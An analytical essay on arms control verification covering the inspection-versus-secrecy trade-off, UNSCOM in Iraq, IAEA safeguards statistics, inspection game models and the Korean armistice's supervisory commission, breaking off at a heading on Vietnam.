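Coe and Vaynman show that if monitors could see whether state B was arming and nothing else, a deal between B and state A would always be possible, however hostile the two were and however much B wanted the weapons. If B cheated, A would know at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Signing would therefore not weaken A militarily, and both sides would avoid the expense of an arms race.

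This result holds only if B can finish little of its arming before A finds out. In the numerical example above, if one period's effort had a 25% chance of success, B would arm even if detection were certain. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short. They also assume that A can always compensate B out of whatever the two are disputing. This second assumption excludes deadlock, in which a party prefers no limit to any limit on offer.

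Hostility still matters in the model because it determines what A would do with the information. A friendly government would have no use for the layout of B's bases. B therefore refuses inspection only if it has a secret near the inspected site and a rival that might exploit that secret.

Coe and Vaynman add in their appendix that, without a deal, state B stays closed to inspection to protect its position in a conflict, even though state A already knows that B is arming. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a banned weapon.

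### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races, the earliest between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and did not need them for battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship. It accepted that it would miss small excesses in tonnage because it expected to notice large ones, and the overweight ships described earlier show that navies took advantage of this.

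Armies and air forces were harder to watch from outside. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. Allied supervisors in Germany after the First World War had shown that close inspection could work, and France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement.

Britain refused inspection because inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" in 1933. The government wanted to hide this weakness from France as well as from possible enemies, because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn about US defences in the Philippines.

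The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The missiles covered by the 1987 INF Treaty sat on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites, so the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could study stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

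The United States eventually settled for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Much of this evidence comes from documents that officials did not intend their rivals to read. In a 1951 report, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it thought that only inspections could assure Soviet compliance. Such documents are better evidence of sincere worry than public speeches are, but they cannot show that the worry decided the outcome. In the INF case, the inspection plan and the Soviet leadership changed within a few years of each other, and either change might have been enough to produce the treaty. Coe and Vaynman note that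 their three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which indicates the size of the cases but not how much of the spending resulted from the trade-off.

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, puts more weight on political change. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a new leader or public unrest makes a state's intentions harder to read. Governments that had relied on an informal understanding then hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring. Those that had expected cheating may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped to produce the INF Treaty. If she is right, a government may accept inspections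 that it refused a few years earlier, even if the inspectors would see the same secrets.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN inspections of Iraq are Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the trade-off. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons permanently and to admit inspectors. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to declare everything it had, the inspectors would check the declarations, and the Council would then decide whether to lift sanctions. Resolutions 687 and 715 also established long-term monitoring, with controls on imports and exports (MERIP, *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War*, 2003).

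UNSCOM's powers on paper were almost unlimited. Resolution 707, which the Security Council passed after Iraq blocked IAEA inspectors in June 1991, allowed UN aircraft to fly and land anywhere in the country. Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, explains in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, written before the 2003 invasion, why these powers were less useful in practice. Iraq had working air defences, so inspectors had to announce their flights to avoid being shot at. Iraqi agents watched the inspectors leave their offices and radioed ahead to sites in the direction they were heading. UNSCOM carried out hundreds of "no notice" inspections with a staff of about two hundred, and Duelfer thinks perhaps a handful were a real surprise.

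Even so, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Daryl Kimball said in *Disarming Iraq*, an Arms Control Association panel held before the invasion, that UNSCOM and the IAEA had removed most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities without full support from Iraq or the Security Council.

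Iraq also deceived the inspectors for years. In May 1995 it offered to answer questions about biological weapons from UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, if he reported favourably on chemical weapons and missiles in June. Ekeus knew that support in the Council was weakening, and his report left out some of his experts' doubts. Iraq then admitted to a modest biological programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. Three weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then conceded that its declarations had been false and that some banned work was still going on.

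UNSCOM now had good reason to investigate how Iraq hid its weapons programmes, but the Special Security Organization, which hid them, also ran Saddam's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide banned work, but he also lived in them. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In June 1996 UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for sites Iraq called sensitive, but the disputes continued.

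Saddam had reason to be alarmed, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US officials had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

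UNSCOM's authority weakened in 1997 and 1998, when the UN Secretary-General mediated the dispute over access to presidential sites. Duelfer argues that this put Iraq and the inspectors on an equal footing before the Council. The inspectors left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which worked in Iraq for only a few months before the United States invaded in March 2003.

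American investigators in the Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer later led, then searched the country. They found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Between 2004 and 2011 the United States also recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s. Before the war Duelfer had written that the regime regarded such weapons as vital to its survival, which fits Saddam's plan to resume the programmes but not the absence of stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons it never declared, so it could not easily prove they were gone.

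Many analysts concluded that Saddam had bluffed to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this for lack of evidence and argue that he was mainly protecting himself. Senior officials in Washington had taken his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts warned that he might be worried about his own security.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This assumes that the United States would have settled for a disarmed Iraq under Saddam. MERIP noted in 2003 that Congress and President Bush strongly backed regime change, which was not the official policy of any other Council member. Saddam and his advisers had also come to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. If they were right, Iraq had little to gain from opening its palaces, even if no spies entered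 them. The trade-off explains well which sites Iraq closed, but it is less certain that opening them would have produced a settlement, because the two governments also disagreed about whether the regime should exist.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

The weapon itself can make the trade-off better or worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare technologies that have both military and civilian uses by how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

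Inspectors can more easily tell a weapon from its civilian version if the two look different, if their makers use different methods, if armies deploy the weapon in recognisable ways and if converting the civilian version takes a long time. When these signs are missing, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, they will also see more that is unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking civilian drone factories for armed models could learn about the country's other military drones and copy the power systems of its commercial ones.

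Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. Some changed over time and appear more than once, which gives 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Information problems were small. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. |
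| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States often accepted close inspection of a narrow range of activities. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Inspection is easier for states to accept when a technology has a narrow range of uses, as nuclear technology does. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose without going in. But inspectors learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since this gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

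Space technology became harder to control as it spread. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds between 1978 and 1989 and failed to agree each time. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much. That report is doubtful evidence, because many of the administration's officials reportedly opposed any ban. Records from the Carter administration are more convincing, because it wanted a ban and its officials still found verification extremely difficult.

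Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its military missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and stood on known launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites improved in the same period, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change mattered more.

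The overall pattern is suggestive, but the classifications depend heavily on judgement. The article describes both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, and both industries as common throughout the economy. Yet it places chemical technology among the cases that states managed to inspect and modern biotechnology among those they did not. It also treats the Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the most difficult group, as support for the theory because its verification is so poor. Counting an agreement without inspectors as a failure of cooperation makes the theory harder to disprove.

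### The inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came close to having inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put US biological defence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

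Those two objections reflect a trade-off between detecting weapons work and protecting sensitive information. The agents are microscopic, and a plant that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Telling the plants apart would have required inspectors to study valuable processes and defensive research closely. The draft limited what inspectors could see, which made weapons work harder to detect.

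But the technology cannot fully explain the American decision. European governments, which also had large pharmaceutical industries, were willing to continue with the same draft. The United States may have had more secrets to protect, or it may have seen less benefit in the agreement. If it expected the protocol to have little effect on hostile programmes, even a small risk of disclosure would have been a reason to refuse.

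The parties did not formally return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group decides by consensus, and its December 2024 session ended without agreement on a set of measures. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Software might help identify suspicious activity in trade records or scientific papers, but the parties would still have to decide what a foreign inspector may see inside a laboratory.

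### Managed access

Negotiators have reduced the trade-off between inspection and secrecy without removing it. Under managed access, inspectors may enter a site, but the host controls what they see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state that faces a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment, remove confidential papers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. Inspectors may also choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

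Other treaties restrict where or when inspectors may look. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Korean armistice, which let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the timing and location of inspections, and inspections under the INF Treaty ended after a set period. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases, where access could have helped the United States choose targets. Iran has since raised this danger about inspections more generally.

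These methods work best if the banned item has a simple feature that inspectors can check without seeing anything else. The INF sensor only had to distinguish one type of missile from another. Designers of privacy-preserving checks on AI hope to find a similar feature. A biological weapons programme has no such feature, because it may differ from legitimate research only in what the staff intend to do with an ordinary culture. A cover that protects a company's process could also hide a violation, and inspectors who cannot remove it have to decide whether to believe the explanation they receive.

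Another partial solution is an independent inspectorate that has full access but tells the other parties only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report any violation and keep everything else secret. Iraq had little reason to trust UNSCOM with its secrets, because UNSCOM's staff came from UN member governments, including the United States, which was trying to overthrow Saddam.

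## How inspectors detect violations and what they miss

Once a state lets inspectors in, they still have to find violations that its officials may be trying to hide. The IAEA has the most developed procedure for this. It works well for nuclear material at declared sites, but much less well for undeclared sites.

### From declaration to conclusion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country. The state declares what material it has and where, and describes the layout of each facility. Facilities then keep accounts, and inspectors compare them with what they find. For each period, the basic calculation is:

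material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero in a store of fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powder or liquid, because every measurement has some error.

A state can also falsify the accounts. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists methods such as overstating shipments, replacing stolen fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility during inspections. Inspectors therefore make their own measurements and send samples to laboratories.

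Between visits, inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is. Whitlock gives the example of Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors, which operators refuel without shutting them down. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in a storage pool, so automatic monitors count the bundles as they leave the reactor core. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again. If they cannot reach it, as with Iran's enriched uranium, they can no longer confirm how much there is.

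The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts determines how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
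| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already tested the conversion process and built the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

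The IAEA has two goals at each facility. The quantity goal is to establish that no significant quantity of nuclear material has gone missing over an accounting period, even if someone removed it a little at a time. The timeliness goal is to detect a sudden removal before the state can make bomb parts from the material. This requires extra visits between full stock checks, because a yearly check of a plutonium store might reveal the loss months too late.

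### Measurement errors and false alarms

Suppose that a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and that the yearly balance has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1%, or 8 kg. A stolen significant quantity is then no larger than an ordinary error. The inspectors have to decide how much missing plutonium should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their options look like this:

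| Typical error | Alarm above | Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 5% | 26% |
| 8 kg | 8 kg | 16% | 50% |
| 2.4 kg | 3.9 kg | 5% | 95% |

With the same instruments, inspectors can catch more thefts only by accusing more honest operators. Better instruments let them catch more thefts with fewer false accusations, but the trade-off remains. A state that stole 8 kg can also blame the instruments, and the inspectors may be unable to prove otherwise.

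In medicine and biology, researchers usually set the false alarm rate by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) argue in *Inspection Games over Time* that this practice is unsuitable for safeguards because a false alarm can have serious consequences for both the accused state and the inspectorate. The right threshold therefore depends on what governments would do after an alarm, which instruments cannot measure.

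### What a sample can find

Inspectors also have too little time to check everything. Suppose that a state has declared 100 sites and is breaking the rules at 3 of them, and that inspectors visit 20 at random. They miss the violation entirely if all 3 sites are among the 80 they skip. The chance of this is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) ≈ 0.51

so they have about a 49% chance of visiting at least one violating site. To raise this to 90% they would need to visit 54 sites.

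Inspectors may visit the right site and still miss the violation. If they recognise a violation only half the time when they are at the site, 20 visits give them a 27% chance of finding one. The state can also make detection harder by concentrating its banned work at a single site. The chance that 20 visits include that site is then only 20%, and inspectors would need 90 visits to raise it to 90%.

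Inspectors also have to choose between frequent visits and thorough ones. Avenhaus and Krieger work through an example with 100 seals in a store of used fuel. A check at the end of the year always exposes tampering, but the inspectors want to find it within six months on average. They could do this with one extra visit checking 84 seals, two checking 50 each, or three checking 46 each. At five minutes a seal, the single visit takes 7 hours, while the three visits take 11.5 hours. The single visit is the most efficient option here, provided that the state cannot predict its date and the inspectors can finish in a day.

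All these figures assume that the violation is at one of the 100 sites the state has declared. If it is at an undeclared site, inspectors who visit only declared sites have no chance of finding it, even if they visit all 100.

### Undeclared sites and the Additional Protocol

American government advisers warned in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Mayhew and colleagues quote, that inspection alone would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large undeclared uranium enrichment programme in Iraq, even though the country had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the IAEA had been inspecting its declared material.

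Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked whether declared material was present. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a reform under which it also examined whether declarations were complete. The Agency could introduce some of the new measures under existing agreements. Others needed additional legal authority, which the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provided for states that chose to accept it.

Under the Protocol, a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. A cloth wiped along a wall may pick up particles of enriched uranium, which are evidence against a state's claim that nobody has handled any in that building.

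Inspectors still need a reason to choose a particular building. The IAEA's analysts therefore map the routes a state could take to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. In one example from the glossary, the state takes used fuel from its declared stock, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. Evidence of any one of these steps could lead inspectors to the others, so they may not have to find the undeclared location first.

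If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. After drawing this conclusion, the IAEA can reduce inspections at some declared facilities. This saves money, but if the conclusion is wrong, the IAEA may be cutting inspections in a country that needs more of them.

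According to an undated IAEA brochure, 136 states have Additional Protocols in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The remaining states give inspectors only the older, narrower rights. Comprehensive agreements also let a state remove material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and must agree on arrangements with the IAEA, but ordinary inspections stop while the material is in military use.

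The OPCW has a similar difficulty with incomplete declarations. Its staff visited 20 locations in Syria after March 2025, and the OPCW (2026) reported that at least two of them might be places Syria should have declared.

### How often do inspectors need to visit?

The sampling figures give the probability that inspectors will find a violation, but not how high that probability needs to be. Researchers have studied that question with inspection games since the early 1960s, when Dresher and Kuhn analysed how to monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models that followed.

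In the simplest version, a state decides whether to comply while an inspector decides whether to visit. Compliance is worth 0 to the state. Undetected cheating gains it *g*, and detected cheating costs it *b*. If the inspector visits with probability *p* and always recognises a violation, the state's average payoff from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pb*

This is zero or less when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *b*), so inspecting at that rate removes the incentive to cheat. The table also includes a case in which inspectors recognise only half the violations they visit, which doubles the inspection rate needed.

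| Gain from undetected cheating (*g*) | Cost of detected cheating (*b*) | Inspection rate needed | Rate needed if inspectors recognise half of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 160% (impossible) |

Weak punishment therefore makes the inspectors' job harder. If a state's allies would protect it from most penalties, so that *b* falls from 8 to 0.5, the inspectorate needs to visit four times as often to deter it equally well, even though the weapon and the inspectors' skill are the same.

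The inspector's incentives are also a problem. If the state always complies, visits look like a waste of money, but if the visits stop, the state has a reason to cheat. In the model, both sides therefore act partly at random. Suppose the inspector loses 1 when it visits a compliant state, 4 when it detects a violation and 10 when it misses one. If the state gains 2 (*g*) from an undetected violation and loses 8 (*b*) from a detected one, the inspector visits 20% of the time and the state cheats about 14% of the time. The inspector loses 1.43 on average.

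Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces a rate of 20%, or slightly more, and the state believes it, the state complies. The inspector's average loss falls to about 0.2, the cost of its visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the commitment as a roulette wheel that determines when the inspector visits. Keeping the commitment requires members to fund inspections even after years in which inspectors find nothing.

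In Dresher's original game, the inspector also has to spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period, and the state can count them. With one visit in three months, and equal values for *g* and *b*, the inspector should go in the first month with a probability of 25%, in the second with 25% and in the third with 50%. But if the inspector goes in the first month, the state can cheat safely in the other two. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency instead of a number of visits, and use a public random draw to decide when visits happen, so that the state would never know that the inspectors had finished for the year.

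These models need values for *g* and *b*, which Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge can often be estimated only roughly or not at all. The values also differ between countries. A state that feels threatened by a nuclear-armed neighbour may gain far more from a secret bomb than a state with strong allies, so the same inspection rate could be too low for the first and higher than necessary for the second. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that some IAEA administrators nevertheless wanted a single detection target for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett replied that they were seeking "a technical solution of a political problem".

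The IAEA now designs a separate inspection approach for each state, based on factors such as the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation. But its analysis of how a state could obtain bomb material excludes any judgement about whether the state intends to, so inspectors cannot directly allow for how much a state wants a bomb. This restriction is reasonable, since members would probably trust the Agency less if it ranked them by suspected motive. It also means that the Agency spends part of its effort on capable states with little interest in a bomb.

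### Evidence that governments read differently

Governments may dispute whether a state broke a rule even when the measurements are clear. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2007), written by a group of arms control experts, notes that governments can have radically different perceptions of non-compliance, and that alliances and the international situation at the time affect the assessment.

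The United States and the Soviet Union disputed the encryption of telemetry, the performance data that missiles transmit by radio during test flights. Each side listened to the other's signals. According to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a 1980s chapter on verification, SALT II allowed the parties to encrypt this data unless doing so impeded verification, but it never clearly defined what counted as impeding. SALT II limited how much weight a missile could carry, but the signals that helped to show this also helped to estimate the missile's accuracy, which was outside the limits.

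The United States could therefore suspect the Soviet Union of hiding a violation even when it encrypted its signals to protect a legitimate secret. In January 1984 President Reagan included encryption in a list of alleged Soviet breaches. The two sides disagreed about how much encryption the rule allowed, so better antennas would not have settled the argument.

### Challenge inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another party's territory, even an undeclared one, but no party appears to have done so since the Convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW trains its staff for these inspections, and in July 2025 it was still reporting to its Executive Council on whether it was ready to conduct one (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

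States may suspect a violation and still not request an inspection. In April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested such an inspection instead.

Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. A Russian official said in Sputnik's *Russia Negotiating OPCW Expert Visit to Donbass for 6 Months* (2026) that Moscow had asked in July 2025 for a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW experts help the state that invites them. Six months later, Russia and the OPCW were still discussing legal and practical arrangements for the visit, which would take place in an area of Ukraine that Russia claims as its own. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, a November article in the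 Russian newspaper Izvestia, that Moscow expected the experts in 2027. Both accounts come from Russian media and give Moscow's version.

In the most recent case, The Washington Post reported allegations that the Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and tested chlorine bombs. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General said that some parties had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), she had offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports and called on parties with relevant information to share it with her staff.

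Governments probably avoid requesting challenge inspections because an inspection that finds nothing would hurt the accuser. The request is a formal accusation, and the accused state has some warning and some control over what inspectors see. If they find nothing, the state can claim it has been cleared, even if it moved the weapons the day before. The accuser may also face a similar request in return. Asking for clarification is less risky, but it lets the accused state decide how to answer.

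The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, since a state cannot be sure that no one will use it. But in the inspection game, deterrence depends on how likely the state thinks an inspection is. After almost thirty years without a request, a government planning a violation could reasonably put that probability close to zero.

### Intelligence from member states

Inspectors who do not know where to look depend on tips, and the governments with the best information have reasons to withhold it. Once a state learns how others are watching it, it can hide better, so a government that reveals its evidence of one violation may miss the next. For example, according to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could pick up.

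Secrecy can also outlast its original purpose. In 1961 the Kennedy administration ordered officials to stay silent about satellite photography, partly to avoid embarrassing the Soviet Union. Jimmy Carter was the first American president to publicly acknowledge, in 1978, that the United States was photographing Soviet territory. SIPRI's chapter suggests that the government might then have published satellite pictures to help win support for SALT II if the intelligence services had not resisted.

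A government with secret evidence of a violation may have to choose between exposing the violation and protecting its sources, which the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call a disclosure dilemma. They argue that an international organisation can help if it can check secret information and act on it without circulating it widely. In their study of the IAEA, they found that governments shared more intelligence after the Agency improved its protection of that material. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. The IAEA was strengthening its inspections in other ways during the 1990s, so better protection of secrets may explain only part of that fall.

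When governments share intelligence with inspectors confidentially, other members still vote on evidence they have not seen, and governments with large intelligence services gain influence over where inspectors go. A government can report an enemy's hidden plant and say nothing about an ally's. Inspectors can guard against a false tip by using it only to decide where to take their own samples, but they have no comparable check on what a member leaves out.

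## Who sits on the body, who pays for it and who decides

Governments choose who sits on a verification body, renew its mandate, fund it and control the intelligence that reaches its inspectors. A government that wants to stop an inquiry can therefore often do so without barring inspectors from any site.

### Korea: two votes against two

The Korean War ended in July 1953 with an armistice that banned both sides from reinforcing their armies. Each side could bring in new soldiers only to replace departing ones, up to 35,000 a month, and could replace a worn-out tank or aircraft only with one of the same type and effectiveness. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was supposed to check this.

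"Neutral" meant only that a country had sent no combat troops to Korea (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). The United Nations Command, the American-led side, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. The chair rotated, and no member had a casting vote.

In early 1954 the British minister Selwyn Lloyd told the UK Parliament that a two-two vote prevented any action. The Polish and Czechoslovak members could refuse to send a team to investigate a complaint or, if a team did go, refuse to agree on what it had found.

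In October 1953 the UN Command alleged that North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission at first refused to send a team, then objected to the wording of the request. When inspectors finally reached Uiju airfield, they found no crates. According to Lloyd, they saw many new combat aircraft, which the North Koreans said had been there since before the armistice. The log books could have settled the question, but the North Koreans would not produce them. Jonsson writes that the Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report accepting the North's explanation. Sweden and Switzerland refused to sign it, so the commission reported nothing.

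The rule could protect either side. In August 1953 North Korea and China asked for an investigation of prisoner camps in the South, where they said the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The four members could not agree on the outcome of that inquiry either.

Even an impartial commission would have struggled with the access this one had. The armistice allowed routine inspections at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. North Korean officials wanted two hours' notice and showed no original documents. At Manpo railway station, inspectors checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the North's declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, described an inspection at Sinuiju that turned up boxes of apples and some scrap metal. He thought the commission would need at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides.

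The two sides' own reports to the commission differed enormously. Lloyd gave these totals up to the end of February 1954:

| | UN Command | North Korea and China |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft removed | 2,838 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles brought in | 62 | 0 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Weapons removed | 57,548 | 9 |
| Soldiers arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |
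| Soldiers leaving | 214,424 | 23,699 |

Lloyd spoke for a country that had fought on the UN side. Low weapons figures also do not prove cheating, since the North maintained that it had brought in no weapons from abroad. The troop figures are harder to explain, because according to Lloyd the Chinese forces in Korea were at least as large as those of the UN Command. A Swiss diplomatic record published by Dodis (1954) confirms that the two sides followed different procedures for reporting combat material.

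Sweden and Switzerland did not always side with the UN Command, which had nominated them. In a secret memorandum, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) complained that the two countries had backed a strict reading of the replacement rule, which let the UN Command replace an aircraft only with another of the same model and series. The UN commander feared that his air force would become obsolete while the North's grew.

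By contrast, when the Swedish envoy in Warsaw asked the Polish government in December 1955 to support a plan to reorganise the commission, the Polish foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador about the request. A week later V. I. Ivanov, the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, passed the news on to the North Korean minister Nam Il, according to Ivanov's journal (*Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK V. I. Ivanov*, 1955).

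### How the Korean limits ended

By 1954 the United States wanted to abolish the commission. The Joint Chiefs preferred to persuade Sweden and Switzerland to resign, which would have spared the United States from breaking the armistice itself. Both countries also thought the commission was useless, and Sweden's representative conceded at the United Nations that supervision had been much weaker in the North than in the South. But neither was willing to damage its relations with China and the Soviet Union by leaving on American terms.

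On 31 May 1956 the UN Command unilaterally suspended the inspection rules. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision records the legal argument that one party to a contract may stop performing terms that the other has broken. The inspection teams withdrew to the border in June. A year later the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, shortly after the American Secretary of State announced that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea.

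In the 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs objected to being bound while the North rearmed. Any party to a mixed-motive problem would object to that, so the memorandum does not establish deadlock. The case for deadlock is stronger by 1957. Jonsson cites the South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, who argues that the United States suspended inspections to prepare for the new weapons. If so, Washington might have wanted to end the limit even if the North had kept to it.

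The lack of joint reports from the commission also made it difficult for officials in Washington to prove that the North had broken the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members had blocked every such report, so the only available evidence came from an interested party. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, told the United Nations that most of the information about alleged violations came from South Korea or the UN Command.

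North Korea and China wanted to keep the commission, which restrained the UN Command far more than it restrained them. According to Jonsson, both North and South Korea wanted it to stay after inspections ended.

### Vietnam: a third member with the deciding vote

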